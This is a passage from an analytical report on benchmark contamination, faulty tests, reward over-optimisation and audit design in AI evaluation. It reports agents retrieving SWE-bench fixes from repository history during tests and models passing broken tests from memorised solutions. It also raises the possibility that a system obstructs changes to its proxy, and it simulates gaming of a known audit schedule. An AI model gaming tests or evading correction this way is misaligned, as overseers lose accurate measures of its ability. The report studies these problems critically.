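Developers whose models appear on the Arena also see what its visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, so developers can already have some of the questions their models will be tested on the following month.

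The researchers measured how useful such data are by fine-tuning three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They used GPT-4o to judge each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
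| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues interpret the gain as a risk of overfitting to the Arena, because it did not carry over to MMLU. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so it cannot show what would happen with live voters.

The experiment shows that training on Arena-style examples helps a great deal on Arena-style questions, but it is poor evidence that the improvement is hollow. MMLU scores hardly changed, and the copy trained on the most Arena data lost less than the one trained on the middle amount. MMLU is also a multiple-choice exam, so it can't measure whether a model has become better at answering open questions. To test that, the researchers would have needed new prompts from people who don't use the Arena.

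One of the fiercer disputes was largely about which models count as open. LMArena objected that the paper put open models at only 8.8% of the leaderboard, when the official figure was 40.9%. The paper attributes 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models whose developers release only the weights. Together that is 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Changes in the mix of questions, a form of distribution shift, can also distort the ranking, even if no developer games it or submits more than one model. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests and kept scores earned on an older mix of questions. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, withdrawing one model halfway through changed the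 order of the others.

### SWE-bench Verified and its faulty tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether models can fix real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix. Its solution counts if it passes two groups of hidden tests, one to check that the problem is fixed and one to check that everything else still works.

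Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task, and in August 2024 released 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Most leading developers went on to report scores on it. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores and urged others to stop, for reasons given in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault.

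At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on details of the solution that the description left open. One task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions, so a correct solution with any other name fails.
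- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the description did not ask for. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, while its tests cover three.
- The other seven had assorted faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the leading model was already within three points of that. The slowdown may therefore be due more to the test than to the models.

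OpenAI audited tasks that a model had failed, so it was also bound to find tests that were too strict. Most tasks with overly lenient tests would have fallen outside the 138 it audited, because lenient tests let a model pass. The audit gives no estimate of how many wrong solutions the benchmark accepted.

### What the models remembered

The evidence of contamination came from a separate investigation. OpenAI noticed that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1. The model could have learned this from release notes published after the fix, without seeing the benchmark. But a programmer fixing a new bug has no such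 notes, so the score still overstates the model's ability.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns, to find out what they remembered. GPT-5 had the reference solutions and could have given answers away, so a second model checked the strongest cases for leaks. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published, some of which are more convincing than others.

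Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identification number and returned the task's description and the correct fix almost word for word, which is hard to explain except by memory. GPT-5.2 received a number and part of a description, and its fix included a password check that was not in the hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in the code exactly, but it could have learned the comment from any ordinary copy of the code, since the comment was there until the fix deleted it. The question given to Opus also included the purpose of the fix.

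All three models, each from a different company, had evidently been trained on some of the material behind the benchmark. OpenAI does not say how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorised or how much this raised its score, so the effect of the contamination on the ranking is unknown.

### Why flawed tests reward memory

Faulty tests and contamination make each other worse. A good programmer and a model that has memorised the solution will both pass a fair task. But if the tests require an arbitrary name that the task doesn't specify, only the model that remembers the name is likely to pass.

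Suppose two models each solve 90% of the benchmark's 418 fair tasks. One has memorised no solutions, so it fails all 82 faulty tasks and scores 75%. The other is no better at programming but has memorised enough to pass half of the faulty tasks, so it scores 83%. As the leading models come to solve nearly all the fair tasks, a growing share of the difference between their scores will come from memorisation.

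The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by about as much, 6 points, in half a year. Memory could therefore account for the whole rise, but this isn't proven, because earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer, and when OpenAI questioned models about them, it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. No model could reproduce a complete reference solution. On the 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

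In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks to be broken. In a separate review, five software engineers looked at each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 to be broken.

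| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks examined closely | 138 | 286 |
| Tasks judged faulty | 82 | 200 or 249 |
| Share of those examined | 59% | 70% or 87% |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16% | 27% or 34% |

The figures of 59.4% for the older benchmark and 30% for SWE-Bench Pro are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of the tasks examined and the second is a share of the whole benchmark. Measured on the same basis, SWE-Bench Pro looks worse, although the two audits chose their tasks differently.

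Three of the fault types make a task unfairly hard. The tests may be too strict, or the description may omit something the tests require or mislead the model. The fourth type makes a task too easy, because the tests barely check the requested feature, so incomplete solutions pass. The engineers judged this the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

A pass rate of 80.3% is therefore suspicious. Sound tasks and those with lenient tests make up 76.7% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 75.3% by the engineers' count, so the best model must have passed at least 26 tasks that the reviewers considered unfair. It may have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or some of the "broken" tasks may have been merely difficult. The audit does not establish which. It provides evidence about faulty items, but does not measure contamination or show how much of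 the rise from 23.3% was real progress.

OpenAI was also judging a test on which it competes, and a company can gain by discrediting a benchmark when its rivals do well. It chose which tasks in SWE-bench Verified to audit by looking at where its own model failed, which would tend to find the faults that hurt OpenAI's score. On the other hand, OpenAI had helped to create SWE-bench Verified, its own GPT-5.2 was among the contaminated models, and anyone can look up the tasks it cites and check whether the tests match the descriptions. The individual examples are well supported. The overall percentages depend on the judgement of reviewers whom OpenAI recruited, and its own two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro differed by 49 tasks. A second audit by people who don't sell models would be useful.

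Scoring rules can distort results outside programming too. The Decoder reports that Llama 4 Scout's overall score rose from 36 to 43, with no change to the model, when the testing company Artificial Analysis began to accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". Llama 4 Maverick, also unchanged, gained only one point.

### Training on the test items

Researchers have also deliberately trained models on test items to see how high they would rank. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes fine-tuning small versions of three old language models, BART, T5 and GPT-2, on the public test sets of HELM. The models reached top rankings on HELM, although they generalised poorly and had little practical use. Since none of them is a leading model today, the result shows that a model can rank high on a public test with hardly any of the ability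 the test is meant to measure.

Accidental cases are harder to recognise. In July 2026 a German consortium released Soofi S, a model with about 30 billion parameters. Soon afterwards, people examining one of its published training datasets found reworded questions from GPQA, a benchmark of very difficult science questions. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in a revised version of their technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*.

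The developers had meant to include reworded questions only from the training portions of 25 benchmarks, which their software identified by name. GPQA has no training portion, but its authors published the whole test as a single file set, labelled "train" by default, so the software included it in English and in German translation. The developers then checked the rest of the dataset and found that the same mistake had let in three more benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. They had not reported scores on any of those three.

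They watched benchmark scores throughout this stage of training and saw nothing odd. On GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, the model's score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, or about 22 more correct answers. Over the same period it gained 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 9 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. The dataset of reworded questions made up about 0.05% of the training material for that stage, and the GPQA questions were a fraction of that dataset.

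It is unknown how much of the 11-point gain came from the leak. To find out, the developers would have to repeat the training without the leaked questions and compare the results. The episode does show that a smooth curve is not evidence that a score is unaffected by leaks.

Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from their results, recalculated the averages for every model and published a corrected dataset. Their software now uses an approved list of training portions for each benchmark, which deals with the original mistake. They will also search future training data for word sequences from their tests, but this search may miss a question that someone has reworded or translated, as happened here.

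Apart from the leak, the developers deliberately trained Soofi S on material resembling many common tests, and they cite similar data in other recent models. This is known as training on the test task, and it makes comparisons with models that had less of it difficult. On HumanEval, Soofi S scored 1.6 points higher than Nemotron 3 Nano, a model with the same architecture. On LBPP, a programming test designed with contamination in mind, it scored 7.1 points lower. Each test has fewer than 200 problems, so chance could account for both differences. The results justify further testing but do not establish contamination.

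### Finding the answers during a test

A model that can use tools can find a benchmark's answers during the test, even if it didn't see them in training. If it can search the web, it may find a page that lists the questions with their solutions. If it is repairing an old version of a program, the project's stored history may contain the later change that fixed the problem. Some agents have found fixes this way while working on SWE-bench Verified.

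Cleaning the training data does not stop an agent from finding the answer during the test. Evaluators can block websites and delete later versions of the code, but they have to anticipate every route to the answer. This kind of leak is easier to detect than training-data contamination, because an agent's log records which pages and files it opened, while a memorised answer leaves no such record.

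Looking something up is not always clearly cheating. Programmers are expected to search for known solutions at work, and a model that finds one quickly is useful. People misread the score when they take it as evidence that the model could solve a new problem, where there is no existing solution to find.

### Undisclosed data and failed variants

Nearly all these cases came to light because something was public. Outsiders could search the data behind Soofi S because its developers had released it. OpenAI could compare models' answers with the reference fixes in SWE-bench Verified because the fixes were on the web. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants because the variants were answering questions from the public. The companies with the most widely used models seldom publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it for reworded test questions. A list of known incidents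 is therefore weak evidence of how common contamination is, and it may make open developers look worse than secretive ones.

Failed variants are even harder to trace on most other benchmarks because, unlike the Arena, these can run on a developer's own computers, where no operator counts the attempts. Few developers report discarded results, though Droste and colleagues disclosed that they had run a final stage of training and discarded the result because it brought no clear improvement on benchmarks. On a test the size of GPQA Diamond, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so choosing the best of ten equally good versions could add up to about 5 points on average. Without the other nine scores, a reader cannot work out how much the selection added.

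## Retrained proxies and refreshed tests in theory and experiment

An evaluator can respond to over-optimisation by changing the measure, for example by retraining a reward model on the policy's latest responses or adding new cases to a test. In experiments, retraining reward models has raised peak quality and delayed its decline. The gains shrink after a few rounds of retraining, and a badly over-optimised policy is hard to repair. Theoretical results provide stronger guarantees, but only when the evaluator knows a good deal about what the proxy is missing.

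### Proxies that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a designer who values several features of the world but can include only some of them in the proxy. The features compete for limited resources, and an AI system keeps raising the proxy for as long as it can.

Their example is a recommender system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than well-being. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each.

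| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Peak | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system takes resources from plentiful features and gives them to scarce ones, which helps. After the peak it does the reverse.

The loss is limited here because a feature at zero cannot lose any more resources. Suppose instead that well-being is 10 − a²/4 when engagement is a, so that each extra unit of engagement reduces well-being by more than the last. The sum of engagement and well-being starts at 10, peaks at 11 when a is 2 and returns to 10 when a is 4. When a reaches 20, the sum is −70, but a proxy that counts only engagement is still rising.

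Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every fixed proxy that omits a feature eventually does this kind of damage, whichever features it includes, under these conditions:

- Utility increases with every feature, but resources are limited.
- For any level of utility, pushing the features far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level. Formally, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact for every u.
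- An omitted feature can fall far enough. For any level of utility, however low, there is a floor low enough that optimisation ends below that level.
- The system continues until the proxy reaches its maximum or grows without limit.

Diminishing returns are a typical reason the compactness condition holds. The more a system has raised one feature, the less a further increase is worth compared with the losses it causes elsewhere.

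### When updates guarantee improvement

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the designer inspect the world at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the system off. This alone is not enough, because a system might destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue between two inspections. If the system is the worst possible one, the designer's best choice is to switch it off immediately.

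Updates guarantee improvement if three more conditions hold. The system must be efficient, which means it reduces an omitted feature only to free resources for the proxy. The designer must build each proxy from the features that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. The system must also change the world slowly enough that those features are still the most valuable at the next inspection.

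In the recommender example, a feature with value s adds 1/(2s) of utility per unit of resource, so the scarcest features add the most. Revenue and engagement quality are therefore the right choice at the start. When all four features reach 5, they each add the same amount per unit and the designer should stop.

The guarantee depends heavily on the designer's knowledge. To stop at 5, the designer has to know how much well-being remains, but the proxy left out well-being because it was hard to measure. The designer also has to remain able to change the proxy, and a capable system might obstruct such changes.

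### A formula for retraining a reward model

A reward model is least reliable on responses unlike those in its training data, and optimisation produces more and more such responses. Developers can therefore collect new comparisons of the policy's latest responses, retrain the reward model and continue optimising. Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to estimate how much this helps.

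In their formula for a single round, the gain in gold score is d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, each one gains

(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)).

Adding up k of these gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

so retraining adds βd log k to the final quality. The table uses the same illustrative values as before, α = 1 and β = 0.4, for which a single round peaks at 20 nats and loses its whole gain by 148 nats.

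| Rounds (k) | Gain at 20 nats | Gain at 148 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 10.1 |

With four rounds, for example, the extra gain at 20 nats (d = 4.48) is 0.4 × 4.48 × log 4, or about 2.5.

These figures are optimistic. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up, so the eighth round is as productive as the first. It also predicts that quality grows without limit as the rounds get shorter and more numerous. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail at some point, because their single-round curve is unrealistic very close to the starting policy.

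Retraining doesn't change the α term, so selection still wastes as much effort on random noise in the scores. It also can't correct faults in the labels, because new comparisons by the same people will contain the same mistakes.

### Four rounds of retraining

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated retraining of a proxy, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a small proxy on these comparisons, optimised a policy with 410 million parameters against it and measured quality on 2,000 other instructions.

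In the first round, quality collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, and the gold score became negative. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL divergence, and the proxy gap had narrowed. However, some over-optimisation remained in every version of the method, and most versions improved little after the third round. These small later gains contradict the formula's assumption that every round is equally productive.

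Training the proxy on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, probably in part because it had more data. But a proxy trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions also prevented the collapse, so comparisons of recent responses help even when the amount of data stays the same. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one when the proxies had 70 million parameters, but with 160 million, combining them worked almost as well as pooling the data.

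Results also depended on the starting policy. The most reliable method was to restart each round from the original policy and optimise it against the improved proxy. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Long training had made its responses less varied, which left reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives. Starting from a blend of earlier policies gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

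The formula describes a policy that continues from where it stopped, which was the least successful approach in the experiment. But the experiment does not fairly test the formula's main prediction, because the predicted benefit comes from retraining before much damage occurs. Each round lasted 6,000 training steps, long enough for quality to collapse in the first round.

### Learning from written feedback

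In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied a policy that continues training between proxy updates. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert judge. The proxy was another copy of Qwen3-8B, which they updated with the expert's assessments of the policy's latest stories.

When the proxy learned only to predict the expert's numerical score, the policy over-optimised within 200 training steps of every update. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert on current stories, but the agreement soon disappeared as the policy changed.

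A proxy that learned to reproduce the expert's full written assessment, with the same amount of data, was much more robust. Ye and Benton measured how much each method raised the expert's scores, as a share of the 39-point improvement from training directly on those scores. The proxy with full assessments achieved the whole improvement. It still achieved around 80% with about a seventh as many assessments (3,000 at the start and 1,500 more at each update). Leaving the numerical scores out of the feedback made no difference.

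The written comments probably help the proxy learn why a story is good. But one kind of proxy also writes an assessment before it gives a score, while the other produces a number directly, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of richer training data from the benefit of reasoning at scoring time.

Revising the proxy's instructions was less effective than retraining it. When Ye and Benton had the expert write a new marking guide at each update, they achieved up to 35% of the possible improvement on stories, nearly all of it before the second guide. On a task in which Claude Haiku 4.5 planned AI safety experiments, new marking guides did no better than the original instructions, while retraining on full assessments again achieved all of the possible improvement.

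Like Wolf and colleagues, they found over-optimisation hard to reverse. In the experiments with marking guides, they therefore had the expert check about 100 responses at regular intervals and updated the proxy when the expert's scores had clearly fallen. Most of the expert's assessments went to these checks and to choosing between candidate guides. The evidence comes from only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and a language model stood in for the human expert.

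### Tests that collect a model's mistakes

Dynamic benchmarks change in a similar way. People look for cases that the current model gets wrong and add them to the data developers use to build the next model. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) asked whether this process keeps producing better models.

The analysis assumes that developers can always build a model with an error rate of at most ε on the current data, and that people find all of its mistakes. The next round's data combine the original cases and each earlier model's mistakes in equal parts. At the end, the models answer by majority vote.

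Three rounds are enough to reduce the error from ε to the order of ε². Suppose the original cases represent the whole population:

1. The first model is wrong on at most ε of the population.
2. Half of the second round's data are the first model's mistakes. Since the second model's total error is at most ε, it gets at most 2ε of those mistakes wrong. The two models are therefore wrong together on at most 2ε × ε = 2ε² of the population.
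3. In the third round, each earlier model's mistakes make up a third of the data. By the same reasoning, the third model is wrong together with the first on at most 3ε² of the population, and with the second on at most 6ε².

A majority vote fails only when at least two models are wrong, so its error is at most 11ε². If ε is 1%, the error falls to 0.11% or less.

Further rounds may not help much, because later models can get wrong what earlier ones got right. After 99 updates, each earlier model's mistakes make up only 1% of the data, so a model with a permitted error of 1% can get every example in one of these groups wrong. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds, and any way of weighting the data and the votes, there are problems on which the error can stay above ε²/8. This is a worst case, and later rounds could still reduce the error within the two bounds.

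To see whether stalling happens outside the worst case, the researchers simulated the process on CIFAR-10 and on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only cases that an existing model had answered correctly, so a perfect score was possible. In 100 runs on CIFAR-10 and 50 on SNLI, the average error levelled off above zero. The simulations gave more weight to existing cases that a model got wrong and included no newly written ones, so they don't show how much new human-written cases would help.

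Wrong labels make matters worse. Suppose 4% of cases have labels assigned by coin toss, and a model answers all the others correctly. The model will be marked wrong on about 2% of cases. All of these have random labels, so if someone collects the model's mistakes for the next round, just over half of that round's data will have random labels. Similarly, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that most of the tasks its model often failed were faulty.

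A more complicated design runs the three-round process three times, adding each combined model's mistakes to the data for the next, and takes a vote among the three results. This reduces the error to order ε³ but takes nine rounds of model building.

All these results concern unlimited data. With no finite test set to overfit, the theory cannot show whether fresh cases protect against adaptive overfitting.

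### When to announce the questions

An evaluator who refreshes a test also has to decide how much to reveal in advance. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) treats this as a problem of incentives and compares it to police trying to stop speeding. If police announce which roads they will patrol, drivers have a strong reason to slow down there and none to slow down elsewhere, whereas keeping the roads secret gives drivers a weaker reason to slow down everywhere.

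Suppose a syllabus has 100 topics, an exam covers ten of them, and each correct answer is worth 10 points to the student. If the student knows the questions in advance, learning one of the ten tested topics is worth 10 points and learning any other is worth nothing. If the questions are unpredictable, every topic has a one-in-ten chance of appearing, so learning it is worth 1 point on average. The table shows how many topics a student learns for different amounts of effort per topic, measured in the same points.

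| Effort per topic | Questions announced | Questions unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

Secrecy works better for the student who learns easily, and announcing the questions works better for the one who needs an effort of 3 per topic. Lazear reaches the same general conclusion, that incentives should be concentrated on fewer topics when learning is hard. The amount of work that testing takes also matters. An unpredictable exam with 40 questions would make each topic worth 4 points on average, enough to get the second student to learn everything, but it would take four times as long to mark.

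The sharp jump between learning everything and learning nothing comes from the example's assumptions that every topic takes the same effort and that learning one doesn't help with another. Training an AI system on one task often improves it on related ones, so preparing a system for announced questions might still give it some general ability.

### Audits on a known schedule

The same choice arises when a regulator monitors a company's AI system after release. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a company that reports a performance figure in each of 12 rounds. An auditor checks four of the reports and flags any that differ from the true figure by more than a margin for sampling error. For a figure near 50% based on 1,000 cases, the margin is about 3.1 percentage points.

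One simulated company that knew the audit schedule reported honestly in the four audited rounds and exaggerated its results by 5 points in the other eight, so the auditor never caught it. Burnat and Davidson also tried two simple strategies against a random schedule that the auditor kept secret. The auditor caught the company in all 30 runs when it always exaggerated, and in all 30 when it guessed which four rounds to report honestly.

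Both results follow from the set-up. Any audit of a 5-point exaggeration exceeds the 3.1-point margin, and a company that guesses escapes only if it picks exactly the right four rounds, a chance of 1 in 495. A more cautious company would do better against a secret schedule:

| Rounds with an exaggerated report | Chance of never being caught |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 4 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

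Secrecy therefore limits how often a company can safely exaggerate. Whether it would take the risk depends on the penalty and the possible gain, which Burnat and Davidson leave out of their model.

A secret schedule also doesn't stop a company from relying on weak evidence. If the company bases its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000, the auditor's margin widens to about 9.8 points, and a 5-point exaggeration goes undetected even if the auditor checks every round. In the simulation, requiring at least 500 cases exposed this trick at the first audit, but the rule would also flag an honest company that had little data. The parameters are invented, so the results don't show how often real companies do any of this.

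### A simulated market for AI models

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated how private tests might affect a whole market. Over 40 rounds, six developers invested in their models, an evaluator published scores and 51 groups of users chose between the models. Funders, a regulator and news media also reacted to events. Each model had six abilities, including reasoning, coding and knowledge. Benchmark scores and user satisfaction were both weighted averages of these abilities, but the weights for satisfaction reflected users' needs. Depending on the run, either language models or fixed rules made the developers' decisions.

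The researchers compared a market in which all 13 benchmarks were public with one in which all were private. They measured the proxy gap as the published score minus user satisfaction, giving the most weight to users whose needs matched the benchmark. In the runs with language models, private tests narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on the other three, which covered clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and following instructions.

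In this simulation, making a benchmark private also changes its weights, which can widen the gap between a model's score and user satisfaction. Suppose an AI model scores 50 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning. If the public version of a clinical benchmark weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, the model scores 60.5. If the private version weights them at 45% and 55%, it scores 66.5. Users are no better off, so if the public score overstated their satisfaction, the private score overstates it by 6 more points.

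When Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same and changed only how the evaluator reported results, the consistent pattern disappeared. In the runs with fixed rules, the new weights alone accounted for 93% to 96% of the change in the gaps. On 11 of the 13 benchmarks, private testing had no detectable effect on the abilities that developers built.

The main result therefore follows largely from the weights the researchers assumed. The simulated market still affects it, because developers' investments determine which abilities are strong when the new weights apply. Predictions based on the models' initial abilities instead get the direction wrong for three benchmarks. The result also depends on the set of benchmarks. When the researchers included a test of specialist knowledge from the start, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widened in the runs with fixed rules.

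The simulation provides little evidence about whether secrecy discourages benchmark gaming, because it represents contamination, training on the test task and deliberately difficult private items by the same change in weights and so cannot separate their effects. Dave and colleagues offer their findings as hypotheses and did not test whether any real benchmark weights abilities differently in its private version. A good first test would compare the same models' scores on a benchmark's public and private items for each ability.

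## Hidden, rotating and replaced tests in practice

Hiding, refreshing or replacing test items makes scores harder to inflate, but developers can still prepare for the general kind of item a test contains. Secrecy also makes errors in a test harder to find. Schools encountered narrow test preparation decades before AI developers did.

### A school district changes its exam

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-grade pupils in a large, poor American city district where exam results carried high stakes. The district used one commercial multiple-choice exam until 1986, then switched to another. In 1990 the researchers gave the old exam to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

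The table gives the median school's score in grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is average for pupils tested in the spring of third grade, and 0.1 is one month of a ten-month school year.

| Subject | Old exam, 1986 | New exam, 1987 | New exam, 1990 | Old exam again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the exam changed but had recovered by 1990. Over the same four years, results on the old exam declined by about four months. Reading scores also fell when the exam changed but barely recovered.

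The table understates the gap in mathematics because the old exam compared pupils with an earlier national sample that was easier to match. After the researchers adjusted for this, the median school scored 3.7 on the old exam, six months below its score on the new one. Among pupils who took both exams, the median was at the 67th percentile nationally on the new exam and at the 51st on the old one.

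Pupils might have tried less hard on an exam that didn't count. To check, Koretz and colleagues gave another group a second version of the current exam, with different questions. The median mathematics score was 4.8, compared with 4.9 on the official version, so lack of effort probably explains little of the gap. The result also suggests that pupils had not simply memorised the questions. Their preparation carried over to new questions in the same style, but much less to another exam in the same subject. A new test that closely copies an old one, as GSM1k did, would not detect this kind of inflation.

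*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, objects that the study does not name the district or the exams. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality, and another district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified. The results come from one grade in one district. Scores on the old exam may have declined because preparation had inflated the 1986 scores, or because pupils learned less of the old exam's content once teachers turned to the new one.

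### Private puzzles in ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In the first two versions, a model receives a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit organisation, publishes some puzzles and divides the rest into two sets. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which means sending the puzzles to the companies that run those models. It reserves the fully private set for its own competition.

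Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, argue that developers can overfit to the private puzzles even if none of them leak. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how this can happen. A developer has a model invent puzzles similar to the public ones and solve them, keeps the solutions that pass an automatic check, and trains the model on the reasoning that produced them. After millions of such puzzles, few of the private ones would be unfamiliar to the model.

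There is suggestive evidence that this has happened. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred in its written reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the benchmark's own colour codes, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI. The model's training data evidently included ARC material, but the public puzzles would have been enough to teach it the codes. Chollet and colleagues cannot say how much such training raised scores on the private puzzles, or whether it was deliberate.

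In March 2026 the foundation replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. Its designers gave the private games different mechanics from the public ones, so that practising on the public games would help less. They also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves, and they never report public scores on the official leaderboard.

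For each level a model completes, the score is

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²,

with a cap for models that are much more efficient than people. A model that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. The foundation stops a model after about five times the human number, so even one that finished every level at that limit would score about 4%. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, which means it failed most levels.

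Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between turns. Many reports compared the higher figure with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. Keeping the games secret does not prevent people from comparing scores obtained with different harnesses.

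The jump probably reflects a real improvement. As it played, Astra wrote compact notes on objects, rules and plans, which looks more like working out a game than recalling a solution. However, outsiders cannot rule out that Astra was trained on many similar games. They also cannot look for signs that particular private games leaked, because the foundation releases results for individual games only for the public set, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes.

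### Watching for leaks

Every test of a commercial model exposes the semi-private games to the company that runs the model. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to keep the data, and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. ARC Prize also monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores. In ARC-AGI-1 the public puzzles are easier, so models normally score higher on them. If the semi-private puzzles leaked, scores on them would rise and the gap would narrow.

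This warning sign works only if the evaluator knows which set is harder. In April 2026 the foundation described the public ARC-AGI-3 games as easier than the private ones, but in its current testing policy it describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. If the current description is right, models should normally score higher on the semi-private games, and a leak would widen the gap instead of narrowing it. The gap would also be useless for a model that scored close to 100% on both sets.

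Repeating the tests could reduce random error, but each run is expensive and exposes the games again. ARC Prize reports a single run for each setting. Its policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but Astra's runs on the semi-private games cost about $17,000 to $50,000.

### FrontierMath and its sponsor

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems made by Epoch AI. Its first three tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems off the web, which protects the benchmark from accidental contamination, but one developer had access to most of them.

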